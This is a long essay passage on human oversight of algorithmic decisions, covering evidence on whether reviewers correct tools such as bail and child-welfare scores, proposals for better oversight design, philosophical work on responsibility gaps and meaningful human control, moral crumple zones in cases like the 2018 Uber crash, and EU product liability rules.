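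In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that workers in the county had also narrowed a racial gap. The difference between Black and white children in the rate of investigation was 9%, but it would have been 20% if the workers had followed the tool. In interviews, the workers said they looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

These workers could form a view from the caller's account and the family's records without relying on the score. That probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the bail judges also had information that their algorithm lacked and most of them used it badly. A narrower gap doesn't prove that the decisions were fairer, because the gap would also shrink if workers overlooked more Black children who needed protection. Both studies concern a single tool in a single county, so they show that reviewers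 can correct a system but not how often they do.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, by Ben Green, considers evidence like this and surveys 41 policy documents. Twenty of them restrict only decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an agency can avoid the restriction by involving a person. Other documents require more, but Green argues that all of them assume people can provide the required oversight, and hardly any include evidence that they can.

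His first objection is that the assumption is false, since most of the research he reviewed suggested that people cannot reliably do what the policies require of them. The later studies mostly support him. The Allegheny workers and a tenth of the bail judges did improve on their algorithms, but a policymaker could not have known in advance which reviewers would.

Green also objects that requiring oversight makes flawed systems easier to adopt. A city council might reject a system that cuts off benefits automatically, but accept the same system if a caseworker has to sign each decision. If the caseworker corrects few of its errors, claimants are worse off than if the council had rejected it. Officials and vendors can also blame her for the remaining errors. But if the council would have bought the system anyway, even a weak check might help, provided that the caseworker corrects more errors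 than she adds.

Green does not want governments to drop human oversight and let algorithms decide, or to ban algorithms altogether. He proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency has to make its case before it uses a system:

1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. It presents evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that any human oversight it plans will work. If the system is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, the agency may not use it, even with a human reviewer.
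2. The agency publishes this justification, and may not use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it.

Under this proposal, an agency would have to show that caseworkers reduce bias when they use the system before it could name a caseworker as its safeguard against bias. Evidence like the Joint Research Centre's experiment would count against the agency.

The main weakness is that the evidence may become outdated. An agency would have to run its tests before adopting the system, probably on old or simulated cases, and the results could change when experienced staff left or the provider updated the model. The agency could repeat the tests regularly, but the public would then have to keep reviewing them. It is also uncertain how many people would read a technical report on caseworkers' error rates, let alone be able to judge it.

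### Whether better design helps

Many researchers draw the less drastic conclusion that oversight fails because organisations set it up badly. The EDPS likewise warns that over-optimistic assumptions about human monitoring lead to flawed oversight. Organisations could change the reviewer's training, how long she has, when she sees the AI's output, and whether they check her work.

One of the best-supported methods is to have the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the system's output, so that the output cannot influence it. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar ways of making people think before accepting advice reduced their reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so employers may find it hard to keep staff using them. The tie-breaking arrangement in *Beyond AI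 advice* also depends on an independent first opinion.

An independent judgement can still reflect the biases of the person who makes it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals who worked without AI preferred Germans to Italians, and recording that preference first would not have removed it.

Training has a weaker record. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before screening résumés. The test, which employers often use in bias training, measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Taking it first shifted choices by about 13% away from stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The bail judges had all received training on their risk scores, but most still did worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which additional facts matter,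 such as whether a defendant can afford bail. This is more specific than advice to be careful or unbiased, but they did not test it.

Explanations did not solve the problem either. The systems in the Joint Research Centre's experiment showed a grade for every characteristic. Some professionals thought this meant the system merely added the grades together, and concluded that they themselves were better at seeing how age, income and education interact. Gaudeul and colleagues admit that their simplified explanations encouraged this mistake.

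Giving reviewers feedback looks more promising. In laboratory studies reviewed in *Man and machine*, members of the public predicted reoffending fairly well when told immediately whether each prediction was right, and considerably worse when they were not. Immediate feedback is not always available in practice, since a loan officer, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

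Giving reviewers more time could plausibly reduce bias, but these studies largely did not test this. The résumé screeners all had four minutes, so that experiment cannot show whether ten would have helped. Bail hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and judges generally made up their minds beforehand from a written report. More time might help someone who accepts scores without reading the file, but it might do nothing for a judge who reads the file and gives weight to the wrong things.

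That difference affects which measures an organisation should choose. Delaying the system's output is a remedy for automation bias, but it will not help much if reviewers mainly err by overriding good recommendations, as most of the bail judges did. In that case, an organisation could require reviewers to give reasons for their overrides, have a supervisor approve them, or limit when they are allowed. In Allegheny County, at least, requiring a supervisor's approval did not stop workers from resisting wrong scores.

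*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (European Commission, EU Policy Lab, 2025) calls for a similar shift from relying on individuals to checking the whole process. It recommends clear guidelines on overrides, continuous monitoring of the decisions that people and AI systems reach together, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. These proposals respond to problems in the experiment, but the paper does not show that they would have prevented those problems.

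An organisation that tested its overseers could keep the good ones and restrict the others. *Man and machine* describes a 2024 study in which Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. In his simulations, letting an algorithm decide only where judges made such mistakes was better than leaving every decision to the judges. The benefits of letting it decide every case were less certain.

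A bank could try something similar, but it would need many cases. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 per judge on average, and left out judges with fewer than 100. The bank could get an answer sooner by planting files with known errors among the real ones, although this would only show whether an officer catches the kinds of error the bank has thought of.

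## Why might moral responsibility require a human decision-maker?

A loan officer who adds as many errors as she corrects might still be worth employing if somebody has to answer for each refusal. People who argue from moral responsibility think that somebody does, and that only a human being can. Their argument has four steps:

1. When a decision seriously harms someone, somebody should answer for it, which means explaining it and taking the blame if it was wrong.
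2. An AI system cannot answer for anything, because nobody can meaningfully blame it, punish it or make it justify itself.
3. The people who built the system may be unable to answer for the decision either, because they could not have foreseen that particular output.
4. Therefore a person must stand behind the decision.

The first step is the least controversial, but its force depends on how serious the harm is. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, defends it for war. He thinks an army treats its enemies like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them. Few people would demand that somebody accept responsibility for every bad film recommendation. A refused loan falls between these cases, and is more serious if a family loses its home as a result.

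Sparrow supports the second step by arguing that punishment has to make the offender suffer, and in a way that would make people feel they had done a serious wrong if the offender turned out to be innocent. If a bank deleted a scoring system over a mistake that turned out to be in the applicant's file, nobody would owe the system an apology. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that a machine can at best give the causes of its output, whereas answering for an action means giving reasons that justify it. A scoring system may list high debts as the main factor in a refusal, but somebody at the bank has to defend refusing people for that reason. A language model could write a fluent defence for the bank, but it would face no consequences if the defence were bad.

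### The responsibility gap

For the third step, Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that responsibility normally follows control. Everyone knows how a candle behaves, so someone who burns her house down with one is responsible for the fire. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user could not have expected that.

A machine that learns while in use doesn't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually fall, but could not have predicted this wait. Because the lift learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable. A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes harm and nobody had enough control over it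 to deserve the blame.

A credit-scoring system that the provider trains once and does not change until the next update fits this description less well than the lift does. Its engineers may still be unable to predict how it will score an unusual applicant, or to explain the score afterwards.

In a footnote about an automated test for lung cancer, Matthias calls it the "trivial solution" to have an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejects this because the test is meant for places that have no expert, and anyone who could supply an expert for every machine would not need the machines. This reason need not apply to a bank, which may have plenty of loan officers and buy the system to make them faster or more consistent. But his objection still has some force there, because if the officer studies each file closely enough to make the decision her own, the bank saves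 little of her time.

Sparrow applies the problem to weapons that choose their own targets. In his example, an aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be costly. He considers three candidates for blame:

- **The programmers** may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people. Even if they did not, a system that learns from experience can make choices that they neither intended nor could predict.
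- **The commanding officer** accepted a risk by sending the weapon into action, as she would by firing artillery that might miss. But the more the weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame her for its choices.
- **The machine** cannot suffer in the right way, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong. This differs from step 4, because an army or a bank can also avoid a responsibility gap by not using the system.

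He accepts that requiring a human to approve each attack would solve the problem for a while. But he expects armies to drop the requirement, because combat is becoming too fast for human decisions and an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator. He also thinks responsibility could be unclear even if they kept it. A fighter pilot who decides to fire may be relying on a computer to identify hostile aircraft, and if the computer is wrong, it is unclear how far she is responsible for the result. The loan officer is in a similar position whenever the score is her main evidence about an applicant.

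### Four gaps, and which of them an overseer could fill

"Responsibility" covers several things, and an overseer may be able to provide only some of them. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps. The table applies them to lending.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | Could the loan officer fill it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame because of what they intended, knew or controlled | The system wrongly refuses an applicant in a way that nobody could have predicted | Only if she could have recognised the error and prevented it |
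| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to the people affected | The officer can tell the applicant only that the score was low | Yes, if she understands the case and has reasons of her own |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its conduct to citizens, courts or parliament | A state-owned lender cannot explain a system that it bought from a contractor | Only in part, because other people made the important choices |
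| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to carry it out | Engineers, managers and officers each assume that fairness is someone else's job | For her own part of the work, but not for theirs |

The overseer is best suited to fill the gap in moral accountability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use this term for the ordinary practice of asking one another "why" questions, often without any wish to blame. A doctor who uses an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to explain her own diagnosis to a patient. A loan officer who has read the file and reached her own view can at least explain that view. If she has only read the software's score, she can give the applicant no more of an explanation than the software could have given.

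She can do much less about public accountability. In a traditional public agency, caseworkers dealt with citizens directly and had considerable discretion. As agencies automated their decisions, much of that discretion passed to the people, often working for private contractors, who turn legislation into software and choose the data. A caseworker at the end of this process can explain what she did with a claim, but usually not why the software weighs one fact more heavily than another. The agency has to keep people who can explain that, and make them available to anyone with a right to ask.

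Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that the culpability gap predates learning machines. In any large organisation, many people can each contribute a little to a bad result without anyone doing something seriously wrong. Philosophers call this "the problem of many hands". An overseer is one more contributor, so adding her may help little unless the bank also settles what she is responsible for.

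### Meaningful human control

If a human signature is not enough to make someone responsible for a decision, that person may also need control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that being in the loop does not give a person control if her job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. Even someone who can change the outcome may lack control if she does not understand what the system can do.

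Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace some of the confusion to the word "loop". A colleague who keeps you in the loop gives you information but usually doesn't expect you to act on it. A person in an engineer's control loop receives information and sends instructions back to the machine. A bank can truthfully say that its loan officer is in the loop when the officer is only kept informed, while applicants assume that the officer also gives the system instructions.

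Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is her own. A phobia can stop someone from acting on reasons that she recognises, while a brainwashed person may respond to reasons that are really someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the corresponding conditions for controlling an AI system tracking and tracing.

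**Tracking** means the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose the bank wants to lend to people who can repay without hardship. Its decisions track this aim if an applicant with lower debts would have had a better chance of getting a loan, and an applicant who differed only in some irrelevant way would have had the same chance. Good results on past cases are not enough to show tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but actually relied on snow in the background, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A scoring system could similarly do well for years by relying on something that happened to go with repayment among past borrowers.

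The condition applies to people and machines together, so the officer can consider what the score leaves out. If the bank's policy excuses payments missed because of a family illness, its decisions can track that policy even though the system has no data on illnesses, as long as the officer learns of the illness and takes it into account. The bank could also use the system only for applicants it handles well, just as a city might give self-driving cars their own lanes to keep them away from cyclists.

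Tracking does not make a decision fair. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while serving bad aims. If a bank's directors wanted to exploit desperate borrowers and the system did this as they intended, the directors would control it and would clearly be to blame.

**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly blame her for those effects. Suppose the provider's engineers know the scores are unreliable for self-employed applicants, but assume the bank will deal with it. The loan officer knows she will have to answer for her decisions, but thinks the scores are equally good for everyone. Together they have the necessary understanding, but no one person has all of it, so the condition isn't met. Santoni de Sio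 and van den Hoven describe the same failure between programmers and military commanders, and count it as a responsibility gap. Hiring a second officer to check the first would not help, but telling the first that the scores are unreliable for self-employed applicants might.

A person can meet the tracing condition without being there when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but she is responsible for it because she chose to drink knowing she would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise reject the view that a weapon is under human control only if someone makes a decision shortly before each attack. In principle, a commander could have control by understanding the weapon and using it only where it will behave as she intends, although they doubt that commanders currently have the necessary training. At the bank, the head of lending could meet the condition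 without opening any files.

### Responsibility before anything goes wrong

So far, responsibility has mostly meant answering for a harm after it has happened. People are also responsible for taking care to prevent harm, and they can fail to do so even when no harm results. If a bank officer approves a hundred decisions without reading them and all of them turn out to be correct, she has harmed nobody, and no applicant has anything to blame her for. She has still failed in her duty of care, and the bank has good reason to object.

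Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this forward-looking kind active responsibility, and describe two ways of lacking it. Some people do not realise that they have the duty. Others know about it but lack the training to carry it out, or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. Some of the bankers and recruiters whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed may be examples of the first kind, since they accepted discriminatory recommendations that suited their company's strategy. Telling such people that preventing discrimination is part of their job would take little effort, but it would do little for an officer who already knows this and whose quota leaves her two minutes per file.

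The instrumental version of the argument from responsibility depends on this duty of care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that people who can always find a legitimate excuse have less incentive to be attentive and skilful. This is plausible, although the judges facing re-election became more cautious without noticeably improving. Having to explain a decision might work better than fearing its consequences, because an officer who must give an applicant reasons first has to find them. The evidence on judges does not settle this, since voters rarely ask a judge to explain a particular bail decision.

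Some of an overseer's duties arise before she starts work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot should check, or rely on others to check, that the aircraft's systems will let her do what she ought to do in an emergency. Designers have a duty to make such a check possible. A loan officer should therefore ask whether she can see the data behind a score and whether she can override it in practice. If the provider has made these questions impossible to answer, part of the responsibility for what follows shifts to the provider.

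### Is there really a gap?

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts the replies to Matthias and Sparrow into those that deny that responsibility gaps exist, those that accept them but treat them as a minor concern, and those that treat them as a serious problem. Either of the first two positions, if correct, would weaken the case for requiring a human decision-maker.

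*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that using autonomous AI need not create a responsibility gap, because people can be responsible for things they no longer control. If a driver with epilepsy has a seizure and injures a cyclist, she has no control of the car during the seizure, but she is still responsible if she knew the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, someone who deploys an AI system may be unable to predict a particular error, but she can usually foresee the kinds of error it can make and ought to know about them.

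Sparrow and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* disagree most clearly about child soldiers. Sparrow thinks a commander who sends children into battle does not control what they do, so it is hard to hold him responsible for their actions. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats the officer who armed the child as the obvious person to blame. The second view seems more convincing, at least when the danger was plain from the start. If the danger was unforeseeable, the chapter concedes that there may be a gap in responsibility.

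At a bank, that reasoning places responsibility mainly on the managers who chose the system, and only secondarily on the officer. It also means that nobody is to blame for some harms. If the managers adopted the system after thorough testing showed that it made fewer mistakes than their staff, it may still wrongly refuse an applicant without anyone having done anything wrong. The same could happen without AI, because a careful loan officer can make an honest mistake that nobody should blame her for. But the applicant would then have somebody who could explain the refusal and reconsider it. The argument for a human decision-maker is therefore stronger if it rests on moral accountability rather than blame.

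Others doubt the gap for different reasons. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that moral responsibility is a practice that can adapt to new technology. In 2022, the philosopher Peter Königs challenged believers in the gap to say more precisely when it occurs and why it would be bad. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the existing concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, about knowledge and control.

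It is also easy to mistake not knowing who is responsible for a responsibility gap, in which no one is. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, the causes included open doors, an absent crew member and poor design. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the case to show that when several people are responsible, it can be very hard to work out who is responsible for what. The same is probably true of many wrong loan decisions. A named loan officer would then be useful because the applicant would know whom to ask, even if there were no responsibility gap for the officer to fill.

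Simpson and Müller, whose position Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are new. For example, bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers and courts have a fair idea of what counts as reasonable care in building a bridge, but the standard for AI is still disputed. Letting technical experts set that standard could make matters worse, because they might sincerely conclude that nobody was to blame when a properly informed public would disagree.

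### Are some gaps welcome?

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that people should sometimes be glad of a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic because every option involves a serious moral loss. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will do something terrible to one of them whatever she decides, and may suffer for years afterward. Delegating the choice to a machine would mean that nobody had to carry that burden, while delegating it to another person would only move it.

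This is a good reason to spare some people some decisions, but it applies to few of the cases where laws require oversight. Refusing a loan to someone who cannot repay it is unpleasant but not tragic in Danaher's sense. Even in the ventilator case, letting a system decide relieves the doctor, but the family of the patient who dies may want to know why. A hospital might meet both concerns by having the system apply a rule that an ethics committee had adopted and was prepared to defend.

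*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues more generally that other practices can serve the same purposes as blame. One purpose is prevention. If a recruitment system rejects all women, a programmer may be able to stop it from doing so again without anyone being punished. Another purpose is showing respect for the victim, and the chapter gives a funeral as an example of another way to do this. There is no equally obvious ritual for someone whom a bank has wrongly refused. An apology, an explanation and a new decision would come close, but somebody has to give them.

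### A reviewer for each case, or a person in charge?

A person could speak for the organisation without having reviewed the original decision. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by pointing to the military chain of command, which already divides responsibility among people at different levels. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. A bank's chief executive could do this for its lending system.

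Both proposals would give an applicant someone to hold responsible, but both have drawbacks. A chain of command can turn into the problem of many hands if nobody has made clear where each person's responsibility ends. A blank cheque may put the blame on an executive who could not have prevented the error, and it is debatable whether agreeing to this beforehand makes it fair. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that a rich company may treat compensation as a business expense, so paying it does not settle the matter on its own.

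None of these difficulties shows that a loan officer must review every application. The managers who chose a system deserve the blame if they chose badly. Public accountability has to come from people who can explain the system as a whole, and the head of lending can meet the tracing condition without reviewing each application. Moral accountability requires someone who can explain an individual decision, but a reviewer could do this when an applicant asks. If she then studied the file and upheld the refusal, she would be giving her own reasons for it. She would also have far more time for each case than an officer who signed two hundred decisions in an eight-hour day, with less than two and a half minutes for each.

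Review on request does not help people who do not know they can complain or have no energy left to do it. The bank could reduce this problem by telling every refused applicant whom to contact, or by having an officer review all refusals and no approvals. Review after the decision also comes too late if the harm is irreversible, as in a killing, so Sparrow's demand that someone accept responsibility for each death supports having a person decide beforehand. A wrongly refused applicant, however, can often still get the loan a week later, unless the house has gone to another buyer.

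None of this will satisfy someone who believes that a person should make every serious decision about another person, whatever the results. On that view, an explanation from someone who reviewed the file afterwards is a poor substitute for the human decision the applicant was entitled to. But the view also rules out letting an officer sign without reading, so a bank that accepted it would have to hire enough officers to decide each case properly. The bank might then question, as Matthias did, why it needed the system.

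## When is it fair to hold the overseer responsible?

A bank that has an officer sign every loan decision will find her signature on the wrong ones too. It is fair to blame her for those only if she was in a position to get them right. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer needs four things:

- **Causal power:** she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
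- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to tell what needs doing and when.
- **Self-control:** she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do the job properly.

On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible. Good intentions make someone a better overseer, but an overseer can deserve blame without them. Their example is a racist who supervises a university's admissions software and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. He is useless as a safeguard against bias, but he is still fully responsible for the harm he does.

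An effective overseer is therefore also morally responsible. If the officer could not have known that a score was wrong, or could not have changed the decision, the bank should not blame her. But it should also stop describing her as a safeguard against that kind of error.

### Testing the loan officer

An officer who may approve a loan that the system has refused has causal power only if her approval can change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which look like ways to intervene but change nothing. If the bank sends her overrides to a committee that always restores the system's decision, she is only an observer. An option can also be real but unattractive. If an override takes twenty minutes of paperwork, an officer with forty files to finish by lunchtime deserves less blame for not using it than one with a free afternoon.

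Some loan officers have found unofficial ways to get this power. *Give Me a Choice* (2024) cites a case study by Strich and colleagues of officers whose main job was to type information into an AI system and tell applicants its decision. The officers began to manipulate the inputs to influence the result. It would have been unfair to blame them for the system's refusals when they were only relaying its decisions. Once they were changing the inputs, they shared responsibility for the outcomes, although the bank's records might have shown only a decision by the system.

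The officer needs only a rough knowledge of what the score measures, where it is unreliable and what she can do about it. If nobody has warned her of a weakness and she has no way of finding out, she is not to blame for trusting the score. But if the bank sent her a warning and she deleted it unread, she is responsible for her own ignorance, much as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash he was too drunk to avoid.

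Self-control includes being able to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind is bound to wander. Automation bias can also become habitual carelessness, and they leave open whether this is a lapse of self-control or a change in the overseer's intentions. The distinction matters for blame. An officer who decided that reading files was a waste of time is at fault, but if almost any conscientious officer would have drifted off in her job, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed it.

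Her intentions may also depend on the bank. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to prevent unfair hiring but also invite only the best candidates to interview. The two duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look less suitable. A loan officer whose bonus depends on how few of her borrowers default is in a similar position, because every refusal she overturns puts her pay at risk. She is still responsible for what she does, but the managers who set the bonus share that responsibility.

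On Sterz and colleagues' account, the officer and the bank are both responsible for a wrongful refusal if both had enough power, knowledge and control to prevent it. Responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided, so the managers' failings do not automatically excuse the officer, or vice versa.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame often falls on one person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

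One of her cases is the self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A safety driver employed by Uber was at the wheel. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Two months later, a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, described serious failures in the software. Uber's system had also switched off the automatic braking built in by Volvo, the car's manufacturer.

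Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct the last seconds before the crash from the NTSB's final report. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but nobody had programmed it to recognise a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. For about four seconds it classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact and first warned the driver with 0.2 seconds left, which is about as long as a person takes to react. The driver had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at her phone. She had had nothing to do for 19 minutes, but Uber expected her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake the whole time.

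Prosecutors charged the backup driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, Billeaud and Snow reported for the Associated Press in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. Newsday's version of their story adds that the NTSB listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and ineffective oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. According to Chiodo and colleagues, all the criminal liability nevertheless fell on the driver.

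Under the four conditions, she probably deserves some of the blame. She could have braked at any time, and she might have seen Herzberg sooner if she had been watching the road, although it was dark. Her self-control is more doubtful, because few people can stay alert through long stretches of doing nothing. But Uber's engineers and managers had far more power over the software, the brakes and the supervision of drivers, and they had months to think about them. Someone can therefore be a moral crumple zone and still be partly to blame. It was unfair that she alone faced punishment for a failure that many people had contributed to.

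Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. When a technician typed certain commands too quickly, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error, so the technician gave another dose. Newspapers blamed the computer, and victims sued the manufacturer. Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of investigation, and that the technicians could not have known about the fault except from patients who complained of pain. An overseer with no control may therefore be less likely to be blamed than one with a little control, because people can more easily imagine what the second should have done.

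Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after highly publicised accidents, but few people outside the bank will hear of a wrongly refused loan. If the officer takes the blame, it will probably happen in the bank's complaints department. A record of "officer error" could still keep her from being promoted, and the bank would not have to ask why the score was wrong.

### How a design can produce a scapegoat

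An organisation does not need to plan any of this. Elish gives the example of aviation authorities, which certify an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who were more used to monitoring the aircraft than flying it. They made a basic mistake, and the plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people. The handover helped to cause that mistake, but no certificate covers the interaction between pilot and autopilot, so under the official standard only the pilots could be at fault.

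A provider could do the same to a loan officer by stating in the manual that the score is only a recommendation and that the officer must verify it. Every wrong score that reaches an applicant would then count as the officer's failure to verify.

Chiodo and colleagues list five places where human oversight can fail: the AI system, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. The person tends to get the blame even when the problem began elsewhere. In April 2025, two men allegedly carried firearms into the Melbourne Cricket Ground, where AI scanners flagged suspicious visitors and staff then checked them by hand. Early accounts blamed human error in the manual checks. But the scanners may have raised so many false alarms that the staff were exhausted and no longer expected to find a weapon.

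A decision is also easier to trace to someone who has little influence over it. When a person takes one final action, such as signing, everyone can see who did it, even if she saw only a score. When she works back and forth with the system, she has more influence, but it becomes hard to tell whose contribution caused an error. Chiodo and colleagues regard this trade-off as unavoidable and think logs of the interaction may not resolve it. An organisation that wants a clear record of who approved a decision therefore has a reason to prefer the arrangement in which that person may deserve the least blame.

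Social media moderation is a much larger example. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, points out that software selects which posts a content moderator sees, and her employer supplies the policies under which she can remove them. In his view, moderators have responsibility without power, and the executives and engineers who designed the process should be held responsible instead. That seems right for the volume of harmful posts and for the policies, but it is less convincing when a moderator had a clear case and enough time, and still made the wrong decision.

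### Feeling responsible and being responsible

Overseers can also misjudge their own responsibility. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second flights. Near the end of each flight, the drone ran into a problem such as strong wind or a low battery, and the participant had seven seconds to choose what it should do. The screen always showed six actions. Some participants could choose any of them, while for others a simulated AI system had greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

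Participants with one selectable action made the most accurate decisions. The researchers had built this result into the experiment, because the correct action was always selectable in the first nine flights, so participants who had only one option just needed to click it in time. Accuracy did not differ significantly among people with two, four and six options.

In the tenth flight, the drone crashed whatever the participant did. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone". Those with only one selectable action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and again there was no significant difference among the latter three groups. The one-option group did not hold the developer more responsible to make up for it. If overseers in real jobs react in the same way, taking away their choices could leave nobody feeling responsible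 for the outcome.

Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible as long as they have a meaningful choice. This is plausible, but the ratings concerned a crash that nobody could have prevented. Participants with six options had no more causal power over that flight than those with one. By the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, none of the participants was responsible for the crash, yet those with a choice of useless actions accepted more of the responsibility. Faas and colleagues warn that an employer could exploit this by giving overseers choices that make no difference.

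The experiment therefore measured how responsible the participants felt, and a bank cannot justify blaming an officer just because she blames herself. The experiment also involved no real harm, and the participants presumably had little experience with drones. A professional who had studied the system's weaknesses might judge her own role more accurately, or might feel guilty about things no one could have changed.

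### How liability differs from blame

A court may have to decide who pays for a harm even if nobody deserves moral blame. Under fault-based liability, the victim has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Under no-fault liability, it is enough that, for example, a product defect injured somebody. The law may also make an employer pay for an employee's mistake. Sterz and colleagues warn against using their account of responsibility as a blueprint for any of these rules, which vary between countries and areas of law.

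The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, sets no-fault liability rules for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December by a corrigendum of May 2026. Under the directive's recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The recitals expressly mention AI providers.

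This will help a patient injured by defective diagnostic software, but not the applicant whom the bank wrongly refused. The directive's recitals list death, personal injury, property damage and data loss as harms that call for compensation, but say that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination "should not by themselves trigger liability". ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

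The refused applicant would have to rely on other law, such as national rules on fault, and might struggle to prove her case because the bank and the provider hold the evidence. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to deal with such problems. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a fault had caused the harm. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree.

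The argument has since revived, with Socialist and Green members calling for new liability rules in a European Parliament debate in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But an obligation to design a system for human oversight does not in itself determine who should compensate an applicant when the oversight fails.

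### Does a signature establish fault?

*When Humans Retain the Signature but Lose Control*, an article on French and Spanish law by the legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta (abstract on the Legal Theory Blog, 2026), argues that an officer's signature does not prove she made the decision. In a fault-based claim, Silva Urdaneta thinks a court should ask whether the officer had a real capacity to control the process, and whether she used it. That capacity requires access to the relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it, and effective power to intervene.

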